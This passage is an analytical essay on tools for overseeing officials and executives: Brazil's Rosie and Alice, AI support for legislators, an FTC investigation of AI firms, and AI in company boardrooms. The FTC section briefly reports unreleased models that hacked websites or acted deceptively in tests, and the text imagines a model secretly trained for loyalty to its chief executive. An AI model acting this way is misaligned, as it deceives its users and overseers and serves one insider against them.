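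By January 2017 Rosie had flagged thousands of claims. Volunteers spent five days checking them one by one, then filed 587 freedom of information requests about 971 reimbursements. The requests overwhelmed the small office that checked claims by hand. The house began sending a standard reply, telling the volunteers to ask the deputies themselves, and the group received only 62 answers, about one for every nine requests.

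The group then turned to the audit court and the prosecutors, and found that a case had to involve more than R$10,000 or R$76,000, depending on its type, to justify the cost of an official procedure. The group complained that this informally "permitted" deputies to steal smaller amounts. A threshold is reasonable for a single lunch claim, but a deputy who overclaims R$700 a month takes R$33,600 in a four-year term. Software could easily add up such claims, if the rules let auditors treat them as one case.

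The group had a rule against naming deputies before officials had replied. One of the founders, then in Italy, broke it by creating an automatic Twitter account for Rosie. Each post gave a deputy's name and state, linked to the claim on Jarbas and asked people to help check it. The two members with him were a little afraid but didn't object. Criticism came a day or two later, when people noticed the account, but he recalls that the argument soon ended because everyone saw the account's potential. Some of the deputies it named replied immediately, and some paid money back.

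Odilla and Veloso give no total for these repayments. Their only specific example is a deputy who returned R$727 for 13 meals on the same day. The Twitter account probably did not prompt his repayment, since the news report about him dates from 2016, before the account existed.

Deterrence may have been worth more. longform.social's *Rosie the Robot*, a repost of a World Bank article, reports 967 tweets and cites the group's own finding that members of Congress cut their spending on meals by about 10% after Rosie's launch. Rosie monitored all the deputies at once, which left no comparison group, so something else could have caused the drop.

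### Why Rosie went quiet

Programmers were easy to recruit but hard to keep. One founder told Odilla and Veloso that many volunteers mainly wanted a contribution on the code-sharing site GitHub to show when they applied for jobs. By July 2021 the project had 155 regular donors, who covered only 62% of the R$4,500 it needed each month. It had joined Open Knowledge Brasil, a larger organisation, in 2018. The founders then left, and the organisation prioritised a new project that makes municipal gazettes searchable.

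The public lost interest as well. Rosie had almost 40,000 followers, but few responded to its posts. Twitter's rules on automated accounts stopped it from tagging the deputies, which made its posts easier to ignore. On 10 November 2022 Rosie stopped posting. One follower blamed Twitter's new charges for automated accounts, but nobody confirmed this, and a memory problem had caused a similar silence in 2021 until a volunteer fixed it. The account was still inactive in October 2023.

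Some of the founders had also been frightened. They kept their passports at hand and memorised escape routes in case they had to leave the country.

An older project, Operação Política Supervisionada (OPS), gave its volunteers more to do. A salesman started it in 2013 with a YouTube tutorial on checking expenses, then asked viewers to photograph the addresses of companies that politicians had paid. OPS later built its own software, but its founder refused to automate everything. "I must leave something for the citizens to do," he told the researchers. By its own count, OPS has led politicians to repay R$6.22 million, and one of them went to jail. It has also struggled for money and attention, but unlike Rosie, it had a donor-funded investigator and regular coverage on a popular television programme.

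### Alice reads the tenders

Rosie examined money that deputies had already spent, while Alice tries to catch problems before the government signs a contract. In *Alice*, Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira (2022) trace the tool to a list of 21 common ways in which tenders restrict competition, which the comptroller's office in Mato Grosso drew up to guide auditors. A typical example would be a requirement that bidders already have an office in the town. The auditors wanted software to read the tenders for them.

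The auditors first had to download the tenders, which were public but protected by a captcha, a puzzle that stops automatic downloads. The planning ministry didn't object to giving them direct access, but its software supplier would have charged for the work and put it in a queue. So one of the auditors used his own money to pay an online service, where people solved the puzzles for about 50 cents per thousand. The team also worked on personal computers at first. They tested the program on two years of tenders, worth about R$100 billion, measured how often each type of alert was right, and set aside the least accurate ones.

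By 2018 the comptroller's office had largely stopped using Alice. The software worked, but its use was optional for each department, and no procedure required anyone to respond to an alert. The office has since rebuilt its procedures around the software, and serious alerts now automatically trigger an audit.

*ALICE*, by Borges, Belga and colleagues, describes how the program works now. It collects about 500 tenders a day from the main purchasing websites and runs 37 kinds of test. Some search the text for suspicious clauses, and others compare the bidders with 46 databases, including lists of companies banned by the government. A pricing test uses past purchases to estimate a normal price range for each item, accounting for quantity, place and unit. The program emails its results to more than 900 people in 312 public bodies, including the agencies doing the buying. If an audit follows, the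 auditors can finish in as little as eight days, compared with about 400 for a conventional audit, so the buying agency can often correct the tender before companies bid.

An alert can lead to a tender being stopped before anything is bought, as happened at the Ipanema federal hospital in Rio de Janeiro. The hospital had published a tender for laminated aprons at an estimated cost of R$16.7 million. Alice identified possible overpricing of R$10.9 million, about 65% of the estimate, according to the trade site Nova Lei Licitação, which relayed the comptroller's figures. This doesn't prove that anyone at the hospital was corrupt, since a careless official can also copy a bad price. In another case Alice found a tender for half-litre bottles of water at R$147.65 each, which looks more like a typing error than fraud.

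The comptroller's totals for recent years, as reported by Rocha and colleagues for 2021, Nova Lei Licitação for 2024 and CGU for 2025, are as follows:

| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases scanned | 139,566 | 118,069 | 284,279 |
| Of these, from bodies the comptroller audits | 35,461 | 19,904 | 88,101 |
| Alerts about those bodies | 4,528 | – | 8,790 |
| Followed up by auditors | 646 alerts | 206 audits | 317 audits |
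| Value of purchases audited | – | R$25.57 billion | over R$35 billion |
| Claimed savings | – | R$257 million | R$2.98 billion or R$2.98 million |

The comptroller's annual report is inconsistent about the figures in the last column. It gives 193,435 as the total scanned in 2025, but its two subtotals add up to 284,279, and its percentages fit the larger number. The savings are R$2.98 billion in the minister's introduction but R$2.98 million on a later page. Billions seem more likely, because the figure combines 70 separate savings and the average audited purchase was worth over R$100 million.

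### How the savings are counted

Between 2019 and June 2022, agencies suspended or cancelled tenders worth R$9.7 billion after alerts, according to Rocha and colleagues. This is the tenders' full value, so it is a poor measure of the government's savings. If a ministry withdraws a R$100 million tender and reissues it at R$90 million, the total includes the whole R$100 million, but the government saves at most R$10 million.

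The comptroller calculates savings separately. They usually come from agencies lowering an estimated price or quantity, or cancelling a purchase that looked fraudulent or unnecessary. This is a better measure, but it can still overstate savings. Suppose an agency estimates a price of R$100, the auditors get it down to R$85, and the winning company would have bid R$80 either way. The estimate falls by R$15, but the government pays the same as it would have without the audit. The measure can also understate savings, because it leaves out officials who write an honest tender because they know Alice will check it.

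Large totals can also include money the government may never gain. The comptroller claimed R$40.61 billion in benefits from all its audits in 2025, of which only R$525 million was immediate. Better checks on tax refunds and credits accounted for R$33.5 billion.

Reading tenders also can't show what happens after a company wins. In its report on 2025, TCU (2026) describes an audit of a road-widening project in Paraíba that found possible overbilling of R$11.5 million and almost 70% of the work unfinished seven years into the contract. Checking the work itself requires site visits, like those the lottery's auditors made.

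### The audit court and generative AI

The comptroller gave Alice to the audit court in 2016, and the court developed its own version. Rocha and colleagues cite a study in which the court credited the program with R$3.8 billion in benefits for 2019. Adding this to the comptroller's figures could count the same tender twice, because both bodies scan federal purchases.

Between April 2022 and February 2023, TCU's technology auditors used Alice to help review 95 tenders worth more than R$6 billion and sent 42 messages about them, according to the court's *Tecnologia da Informação*. The court and its state counterparts have designed a shared version, Alice 360, in which each court can set its own risk thresholds.

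The court now also has a generative AI chatbot, ChatTCU. According to TCU (2025), it answers staff questions about rules, past rulings and administrative matters, and can run AI agents that carry out longer tasks using the court's internal systems.

In July 2026 the court began putting AI summaries at the top of rulings and other documents in its public search, according to Grupo JML (2026). The summaries could help citizens who would never read a long ruling on a road contract. The system writes each summary when somebody first opens the document, then shows the same summary to later readers. This keeps costs down, but it also means that one mistake can mislead many people.

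### Volunteers and the state compared

The state's auditors have much better data than the volunteers Odilla and Veloso interviewed. The volunteers could see who owned a company, but they lacked the personal data to tell whether the owner was a politician's cousin or just had the same surname.

The volunteers had more freedom than the comptroller or the audit court to choose whom to investigate. The president appoints the comptroller, who is a minister, and the presidency, the defence ministry and the foreign ministry have their own internal auditors instead. Congress chooses six of the audit court's nine members, which may make the court less eager to investigate deputies' meal expenses. But the volunteers depended on Congress to publish its receipts and on Twitter to carry their posts, and neither had any obligation to them.

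Only the audit court can order an agency to suspend a tender. The comptroller makes recommendations, and managers have good reason to follow them when they know that prosecutors or the court may later hear about the case. Rosie could only try to draw public attention. Odilla and Veloso conclude that open data and a way to report wrongdoing are not enough if the authorities do nothing. Both volunteer projects began naming politicians only after official channels failed.

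Rosie and Alice also handled mistakes differently. Rosie named deputies and asked the public to check the claims, so an innocent deputy could face accusations before anybody had looked at the receipt. Alice's alerts go privately to auditors and the agency concerned, and the comptroller retires tests that perform badly. In 2025 internal auditors at Brazil's defence ministry turned Alice's alerts into advice for purchasing staff. *Matriz de Evidências*, a table of alerts checked for a proper legal basis, includes one about a military hospital that required a company to be registered with an official body. The checkers rejected the alert because the hospital would ask for the registration only after awarding the contract, and the requirement had not harmed any bidder.

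Private checking is fairer to the people involved, but it makes Alice hard to judge. The 2021 figures don't give its *precision*, the share of its alerts that were correct, because they don't show how many of the 646 alerts the auditors confirmed. The auditors recorded no analysis of the other 3,882, although Rocha and colleagues note that some may have been settled informally. Odilla's study of 31 Brazilian anti-corruption tools, summarised in BIT-ACT (2023), found little concern about bias in their code and a lack of transparency in most of the government's tools.

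The comptroller has since built Alice into the federal purchasing system, so officials can check a draft tender before publishing it. This makes it easy to catch overpriced items, such as a R$147 bottle of water. It could also help a dishonest official, who can keep rewording a rigged tender until the alerts stop.

Publishing old alerts would make that harder to get away with. The comptroller could release each alert, with the auditors' decision, once the contract is signed. Volunteers could then investigate the alerts that auditors never reached, and anyone could calculate how often Alice's alerts are correct.

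## Equipping legislatures and regulators

Anyone can see that R$147 is too much for half a litre of water. Legislators also have to judge whether a department has set the right limit on air pollution or uses a sound test for benefit fraud, which few of them are trained to do. The officials they question produce most of the records that legislators rely on and may have worked on the subject for years.

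Judges have the same difficulty. While the US Supreme Court was deliberating on a technical air-pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) sees this as part of a trap. Governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but the more they rely on experts, the harder those experts are for anyone else to check.

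One of his examples is the American limit on fine-particle pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments, and explained the result in a 200-page preamble, although the law calls for a "concise general statement".

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for a legislature to watch an agency. In *police-patrol oversight*, legislators inspect a sample of the agency's work on their own initiative. In *fire-alarm oversight*, they give citizens and interest groups ways to complain, such as a right to comment on draft rules or to sue, and investigate when somebody does. Brazil's audit lottery worked like a police patrol, and Rosie's tweets were closer to a fire alarm.

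McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress has good reason to prefer fire alarms to patrols, which spend a lot of time on officials who have done nothing wrong. Magazinnik explains in *The Bureaucracy*, a lecture at MIT, that watching an agency perfectly is either impossible or too expensive. Ten years after McCubbins and Schwartz, political scientists were still divided. According to *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994), some expected experts to mislead legislators systematically, while others trusted oversight to prevent it.

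Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators rely on affected parties to complain, works only if those parties notice the harm. An oil refining company will read a rule that costs it money and has lawyers to complain, but people who each lose a few dollars a month may never find out why.

AI greatly reduces the work of routinely checking what agencies do. Suppose an agency issues 300 rules a year and nine contain a serious error. A legislative committee has four researchers, each with 1,500 hours a year, and checking one rule against its evidence takes 100 hours. They can check 60 rules a year, and a random selection of 60 would include about two of the errors. If software cuts the work to ten hours a rule, they can check all 300 in half their time. Even if they miss three errors in ten, they would find about six.

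AI also makes it easier for outside groups to raise fire alarms. A small charity can ask a chatbot which part of a 200-page rule affects its members. But a company can also use one to overwhelm the agency with objections, and Caputo reports that AI-generated comments are already flooding American rulemakings. He suggests verifying that each comment comes from a real person, and counting near-identical comments as a sign of public feeling without treating each one as new evidence.

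### Staff and expert advice

Congress has chosen to work with less expertise than it once had. In 1995 a new Republican majority cut House committee staff by at least a third and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written technical reports for Congress since the 1970s. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, now does some of this work and formed a science and technology team in 2019. Britain's Parliament has had a small technology office since 1989, though it writes briefings and doesn't audit departments. Brazil's Congress has more powerful help from its audit court, which can suspend a tender.

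Caputo describes congressional offices as small and not growing, and says committee staff can't match an agency's specialists. He proposes that the GAO and Congress's other support agencies build AI tools for its members, perhaps with a revived Office of Technology Assessment to examine agencies' systems. Shared tools seem better than leaving every office to choose its own chatbot, because specialists could test one tool properly and both parties could use it.

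### What legislatures use AI for

In March 2024 the US House banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because of worries about data leaks. In September 2025 it announced that up to 6,000 staff would get access for a year. The number of licences doesn't show how much staff use Copilot for oversight, since an aide can use it all day to answer constituents' letters.

Using AI for drafting and correspondence helps oversight only if aides spend the time it saves on oversight. It can even make oversight worse. ChatGPT produced a polished data-centre ordinance for Kingsland's council to vote on, but the council had no better means of checking it. The time saved on letters may not last, because campaigners can use AI to send more of them.

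An AI tool for oversight has to identify the reasons for a proposal and get the details right. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) tested this on 15 Romanian bills. Six models were given each bill five times and asked for its most likely official justification. Another model then scored the 450 answers against the real explanatory memoranda. On overall closeness, three models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 4.6 out of 5, and three open-weight models from Meta averaged between 3.75 and 4.

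The models did well on standard bills, such as those that put a European directive into national law. For more unusual political proposals, they invented plausible reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually found the right kinds of argument but sometimes included fabricated article numbers or wrong dates. An aide would have trouble spotting these errors because the surrounding argument is sound.

Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. A bigger problem for overseers is that the test rewards the model for reproducing the official case. A committee already has that case and wants to find its flaws, which takes a different skill. Lucau and Voicu also recognise that an AI judge may share the blind spots of the models it marks.

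### Caputo's proposal

US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo wants to change administrative law so that outsiders can check these systems, and to give those outsiders AI of their own. His aim is *scrutability*, meaning that people who had no part in a government decision can understand the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind it and find out which official or institution is responsible.

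For Congress, he imagines a system that holds the full record of every major rule. An aide could ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate or which alternatives the agency considered. The system could also warn her that a new rule relies on an interpretation of an old law that extends the agency's powers, years before the issue comes up in a lawsuit.

When an agency relies on an AI system to make rules or decide cases, it would have to add a "Model and System Dossier" to the official record. The dossier would be longer for a system that recommends denying disability benefits than for one that helps with minor decisions. Caputo suggests these contents:

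| Part of the dossier | Questions for the agency |
|---|---|
| Role | Does the system advise or decide, and does a person review its output? |
| Data | What did it learn from, and what are the gaps? |
| Performance | How often is it wrong, and for which groups? |
| Stress tests | What can fool it, and what has the agency fixed? |
| Monitoring | How would the agency notice it getting worse? |
| Explanations | What can anyone reconstruct about a single decision? |
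| Change log | What changed, when and why? |
| Responsibility | Who owns the system and can approve changes? |
| Vendor terms | Can the government audit it, and what does the company keep secret? |

An agency can change how a rule works without amending its text, by updating the model that applies it. Caputo would therefore require a new public process after a "material" change. A change could be material if it shifts the rate of approvals, makes the system rely on different factors, affects some groups more than others, or replaces the system's basic design. The agency would usually have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the likely effects. If the update in effect amended the rule, the agency would have to follow the normal procedure for amending rules.

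A threshold for material changes gives agencies a reason to keep each update just below it. If a shift of two percentage points in the denial rate triggers the process, ten updates of one point each could raise the rate by ten points without any notice. Comparing each version with the last one that went through the full process would prevent this.

Caputo calls his standard for the courts "deference to audit". If an agency has produced the dossier, tested and monitored its system, and had an independent auditor confirm that it met the standards, judges would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. Someone who lost her benefits could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed, but not just by arguing that AI is untrustworthy.

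One objection is that this adds paperwork to a system that already takes three years to change a number. Caputo replies that one audit can cover every decision a system makes, so checking two million claims needn't cost much more than checking two thousand. He accepts that his proposal fails if audit costs rise in proportion to the systems' complexity.

The plan is weaker on independence. Caputo proposes three kinds of auditor: units inside each agency, outside bodies such as the GAO and inspectors general, and a central reviewer for the most important systems, possibly in the White House budget office. A president who wanted a biased system could pressure both that office and the agency's own unit, and a favourable audit would then make the system harder to challenge in court. Making judicial deference depend on an audit by the GAO, which works for Congress, would be safer.

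The dossier also describes the system more than the orders people give it. A faithful AI could have an excellent dossier and still compile a list of claimants who attended protests because a minister asked for one. Overseers would also need to see the minister's prompts. Since the proposal covers rules and individual decisions, it would do little about military uses such as choosing targets.

### Legislators who would rather not know

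Caputo concedes that AI can't make legislators oversee an agency if they don't want to. They may find oversight politically damaging, or prefer to let officials make unpopular decisions and then blame them.

Legislators' reluctance to monitor agencies is a serious limit, but it varies. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point out that congressional committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, despite a lingering belief that they are unwilling to. Responding to a "fire alarm", an outside complaint about an agency, can make a committee chair look good to voters and interest groups.

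AI tools that speed up analysis should help most where legislators lack time. A legislator who can't spare an aide for a month may start an inquiry that takes two days. The tools won't help if her party would punish her for embarrassing its own president. Giving them to every legislator, including the opposition, partly avoids this problem, because a committee chair who ignores a bad rule then has to expect a rival to find it.

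### Checking a rule against its evidence

Suppose the imaginary Department of Benefits finishes its rule on fraud checks, under which an AI system will suspend suspicious claims until the claimants prove they are eligible. The department handles two million claims a year and expects the system to suspend 5% of them, or 100,000. It assumes that 40% of the suspended claims are fraudulent and that stopping each of those saves $6,000. Running the system costs $60 million a year, and the department values the harm to each honest claimant at $200. The rule therefore appears to produce a net benefit of $168 million a year.

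Suppose a committee has three researchers to review the 9,000-page record behind a department's rule. They should use their own AI tool, because the department could design its chatbot to play up the rule's benefits, a risk that Caputo acknowledges. Before relying on the tool, they could alter 20 numbers in a copy of the record and see how many of the changes it catches.

They then ask it to list every number behind the $168 million, with the page that supports each one, and to look for other estimates of each. A researcher opens each page. The 40% comes from a trial in which staff had already picked out claims that looked suspicious. A second trial, on page 6,112, covered ordinary claims, and only 15% of the claims suspended in it were fraudulent.

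| Share of suspended claims that are fraudulent | Harm per honest claimant | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $200 | $168 million |
| 15% | $200 | $13 million |
| 15% | $500 | –$12.5 million |

At $200 per honest claimant, the rule breaks even when about 13% of the suspended claims are fraudulent. At $500, the break-even share is about 17%. So if the second trial is right, the case for the rule depends on how bad it is for an honest person to go without benefits while she proves her eligibility. That is partly a value judgement, which the committee should make itself. Caputo warns of "value laundering", in which officials hide such choices behind apparently neutral software.

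The committee can now ask the department why it preferred the first trial and whether both trials used the same version of the system. The dossier's change log should show whether the versions matched. The log would also matter later, because an update could raise the suspension rate from 5% to 8%, suspending another 60,000 claims a year, without any change to the rule's text.

But the department compiled the record. If it left out the second trial, no amount of searching would find it.

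### Powers to compel answers

Some overseers can demand information that an organisation would rather leave out. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, legally enforceable orders much like subpoenas. The agency had started its investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

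The FTC demanded documents from large AI companies after several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Investigators can use these to compare what a company told its customers about safety with what its staff knew.

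Unlike a reporter, the FTC could demand these files without suing first. It can also question people, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). If a document is missing, an investigator can ask an executive under oath whether it ever existed.

A company can petition to limit or cancel an FTC demand, but the full Commission decides the petition (FTC, 2025). If the company still doesn't comply, the Commission can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Most disputes probably don't get that far, since the FTC says it is routinely willing to narrow or postpone its requests. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

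The FTC's powers fit some abuses better than others. If a chief executive secretly trained a model to be loyal to him while the company advertised it as serving its users, that could count as deception. But consumer protection law might not cover a chief executive who openly used a faithful AI to gain influence over the government.

The president also has a lot of control over the FTC. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the 90-year-old arrangement that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the president. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which deals with AI companies' safety incidents. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to confirm this. The evidence is thin so far, because OpenAI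 received a similar demand for documents and the FTC has also demanded testimony from people it hasn't named at other AI companies.

Congress could look into this by requesting both document demands, in confidence if necessary. An aide could then use a model to list every question the FTC asked Anthropic but not OpenAI, then ask Ferguson to explain the differences.

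## Equipping company boards

The FTC needed a legal demand to get internal files from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company's own directors can ask for the same files without one, and they can dismiss the chief executive if they don't like what they find. These powers should make a board a very strong overseer, but most directors know far less about the company than the chief executive does.

Directors who don't also work for the company have little time to oversee it. They typically meet only a few times a year, and many sit on several boards, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*. They also depend on the people they supervise to write their board papers. *Using AI in the Boardroom*, a memo by DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz for the consultancy PwC, says that boards get nearly all of their information from management. *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*,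 a 2025 analysis by Larcker, Seru and colleagues from Stanford and the Hoover Institution, cites a Deloitte study from about twenty years earlier, which found that directors often didn't receive the measures they considered important.

### The right to inspect and the duty to monitor

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors can inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?* (Manwaring, 2016) describes this access as "virtually unfettered" and broader than a stockholder's. A Delaware court reaffirmed this right in 2019, in a case that the founder of the pizza chain Papa John's brought while he was still a director, according to Troutman's *Court of Chancery Reaffirms Directors' Broad Books-And-Records Inspection Rights* (2019). A director should generally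 see at least as much as the rest of the board, according to Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records*.

Courts sometimes limit a director's right to see company records. Pileggi (2016), in *Court Limits Director's Access to Corporate Records*, reports one such case involving a waste company. A bigger practical problem is that a director has to know what to ask for, and her request reveals her suspicions to management.

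Delaware directors also have a duty to monitor the company, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. They must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention, and they must not ignore the red flags it raises. Carelessness alone isn't enough for a breach, so most of these lawsuits fail. But in 2019 the state's Supreme Court let one go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system at all for hearing about food safety.

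If there are no red flags, directors may rely on what management tells them. This gives them a reason not to look too hard, since a director who never ran an AI search may be safer in court than one who ran it and didn't follow up. Larcker and colleagues expect AI monitoring to raise a lot of red flags, and warn that boards will have to avoid creating a paper trail that increases their own liability.

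### What AI can do for a director

The easiest way for directors to use AI is to have it read the board papers. A Swiss chair whom INSEAD Knowledge calls Alexander runs his papers through ChatGPT before each meeting to get questions and options. Another chair, in the Netherlands, asked Claude to re-examine four of her board's conclusions. Claude's analysis supported three, and the board went back and argued about the fourth.

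Past papers and minutes may be more useful for oversight, because they show what has changed. Suppose management reported customer complaints every quarter for three years, then replaced the figure with a satisfaction score just as complaints doubled. A director with twelve 400-page sets of papers would probably miss the switch. A model could list every measure that had disappeared, and she could ask management why. She can also compare management's claims with outside data, such as competitors' accounts.

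But a tool that reads only management's papers is limited to what management chose to put in them. One chair asked INSEAD Knowledge's researchers how AI could make a board more independent if the AI had learned only from management's data. The researchers describe a board that approved a safety plan based on surveys that covered the company's employees but not its contractors. Accidents fell among employees and rose at the contractors' sites. This could have happened without anyone intending it, and a better summary of the surveys wouldn't have prevented it.

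Larcker and colleagues expect executives to prepare with AI too, by rehearsing their presentations against a model and asking it for the greatest weaknesses in their arguments. A dishonest executive would use the answers to decide what to leave out of the presentation instead of fixing the argument.

Direct access to the company's systems avoids this problem. Larcker and colleagues point out that an AI interface connected to all of a company's data would let directors find out almost anything about it. They doubt boards would want this, partly for legal reasons and partly because directors with that much information might start trying to run the company. It seems workable to let outside directors search just a few kinds of records whenever they like, such as safety tests, incident reports and internal audits.

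It matters who can see what directors ask an AI. NTU (2026), a university in Singapore, warns that directors who quietly use public chatbots risk leaking sensitive data, and recommends that companies give every director the same secure AI agent. DeNicola and colleagues also want directors to stay on company-approved systems. They suggest that the company's lawyers consider whether management should review directors' prompts, since regulators or plaintiffs might later obtain them. Letting management review the prompts would be a mistake if they are about management. The board could instead have its own secure system, and a lawyer who works only for the outside directors could hold the logs.

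### How many boards use it

INSEAD Knowledge's researchers spoke to more than 50 board chairs, vice-chairs and committee heads between June and September 2024, and very few had made AI part of their board work. In PwC's October 2025 survey, which DeNicola and colleagues cite, 35% of 556 directors said their boards had brought AI into their oversight. The increase may be real, but the two groups aren't comparable. PwC also sells advice on the subject, and its definition is broad enough to include using AI to keep up with trends.

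Chief executives seem to be adopting AI faster than boards. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, cite a large international survey in which AI use by top executives rose by more than 50% in 2025, and chief executives used it more often than their colleagues.

A few organisations have brought AI into their boardrooms. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) lists a pilot at Lloyds Banking Group, a non-voting observer at Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company and a voting member at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. Giving an AI a vote is a poor way to strengthen a board, because whoever configures the AI can influence that vote, and a chief executive could use it to gain an obedient colleague. Most countries still require directors to be human, and those directors remain responsible for decisions they make on an AI's advice.

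### An AI board against six human ones

Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, gave the same business case to six human boards and one board of AI agents. The human participants were members of INSEAD's Advanced Board Programme, according to GUBERNA, a Belgian institute for directors. Each AI agent had its own memory and viewpoint, and could adjust its goals during the meeting.

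The boards worked from the same agenda for a two-hour meeting. Human experts and AI assessors then judged them on eight criteria, including the quality of the decision, use of facts, depth of discussion and the chair's performance. The AI board did better on almost all of them. Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, quotes assessors who said the human board "hesitated and circled around options" and engaged little with the papers it had received in advance. The AI board cited figures from the documents, noticed inconsistencies in them and turned its decisions into concrete steps. It was weaker on the informal and personal side of board work.

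This is decent evidence that AI reads board papers more carefully than busy people do. It is weaker evidence about whole boards, because there was only one AI board and one case, and people on a course have less at stake than real directors. AI assessors may also prefer the way AI writes, although the human experts came to similar conclusions. The exercise tested how well a board discusses the papers it has, but not whether it notices that a paper is missing, which is the harder part of an overseer's job.

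Bana and Julka describe another study in which researchers brought AI into executive meetings at the Austrian company Giesswein. The AI helped mainly by interrupting habitual thinking and slowing decisions enough for people to reflect, and it helped only when the executives questioned its output.

### When the chief executive has an AI adviser too

Boards advise chief executives as well as supervising them, but to get advice, a chief executive has to show the board what she doesn't know. Ferreira and Li study what happens when she can ask an AI privately instead. They conclude that shareholders choose a less independent board, even if the AI gives worse advice than the directors.

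The model has two periods. In the first, the chief executive makes an effort to find a deal and then tries to assess it, which she manages half the time. If she fails, she can keep quiet or ask the board, which gets the answer right with probability *p*. She earns a bonus *w* if the deal succeeds.

Asking for help is risky for a chief executive because it shows the board that she couldn't solve the problem alone. A chief executive who has failed once has a one-in-three chance of solving the next problem, compared with one in two for a new hire, so a board that is free to dismiss her will do so. Shareholders choose how independent the board is. Ferreira and Li represent that independence by π, the probability that the board will be willing to fire her. Keeping her job is worth *B* to her.

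Now give her an AI that solves a fraction *k* of the problems she can't. If she asks the board, she can expect *pw* from the bonus and (1 − π)*B* from her job. If she asks the AI, she expects only *kw* from the bonus but certainly keeps her job. She will go to the board only if

*pw* + (1 − π)*B* ≥ *kw* + *B*, which means π ≤ (*p* − *k*)*w*/*B*.

As the AI improves, the board's independence, π, has to fall. If the board stayed as independent as before, the chief executive would stop sharing her problems with it. Shareholders want her to have the better advice, so they choose a friendlier board.

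There is also an indirect effect through her pay. The AI makes failure less costly for her, so a smaller bonus is enough to get her to look for deals. But a smaller bonus also makes the board's help worth less to her, which pushes π down further. These are the results with the values that Ferreira and Li use in their figures, plus an assumed improvement in the board's advice in the last row:

| | Bonus, as a share of the deal's value | Board independence (π) | Chance that the board replaces her |
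|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.0% | 0.50 | 25% |
| AI solves 20% of the problems she can't | 3.3% | 0.28 | 14% |
| AI also cuts her own failure rate from 1/2 to 1/3 | 2.7% | 0.23 | 8% |
| AI solves 20%, and the board's success rate rises from 60% to 70% | 3.3% | 0.35 | 17% |

In the second row, the chief executive still takes her problems to the board and never uses the AI instead. But because she could, shareholders weaken the board. The company then keeps more chief executives it should have replaced, and loses money as a result. AI that makes her better at her own job raises profit, though it also reduces the board's independence.

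The last row shows that giving the board AI as well helps, but only partly. If AI improves the board's advice and the chief executive's private alternative by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same but her bonus still shrinks, so independence falls. To reverse the result, AI would have to help directors considerably more than it helps her.

More surprisingly, tools that let the board discover her problems without being told make no difference in the model. If the board finds out for itself, it gives her the same advice and is just as likely to fire her as if she had come forward, so she is no worse off for being caught.

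That conclusion depends on the board being unable to punish her for keeping quiet. Ferreira and Li accept that she would share more readily if the board could prove she had withheld something and her contract penalised it. They think contracts can't do this for complicated strategic decisions, which nobody can describe in advance. Writing such a contract seems much easier for a list of specific facts, such as failed safety tests or her own financial interests. Generous severance pay would also change the result, since she would have less to fear from dismissal. Ferreira and Li cap it in their model, as tax rules and investors tend to in practice.

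The model also assumes that the board gives better advice than the AI, which may already be doubtful for some decisions. In a poll of 500 chief executives that Yakubovich and colleagues cite, 94% thought AI could give better counsel than at least one of their directors, although having one weak director would be enough reason to agree. If the AI's advice became better than the whole board's, the chief executive would never ask directors for help, and they would have to find out about her problems some other way.

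Nobody has yet tested the model's predictions on real boards, but Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues in which people with access to AI advice largely stopped saying "I don't know" and gave more answers, fewer of them correct. A chief executive who responded to AI advice in the same way might not realise she needed the board.

The model's main limitation for checking principals is that its chief executive hides only her own shortcomings. A friendlier board might persuade her to admit that she can't value an acquisition, but it wouldn't persuade a chief executive to admit that he was training the company's AI to be loyal to him. A tool that finds things out independently could matter a great deal in that case.

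### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had more power over its chief executive, Sam Altman, than most boards do. OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board controlled the company that made ChatGPT. A majority of directors could dismiss him, and investors such as Microsoft had no vote. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

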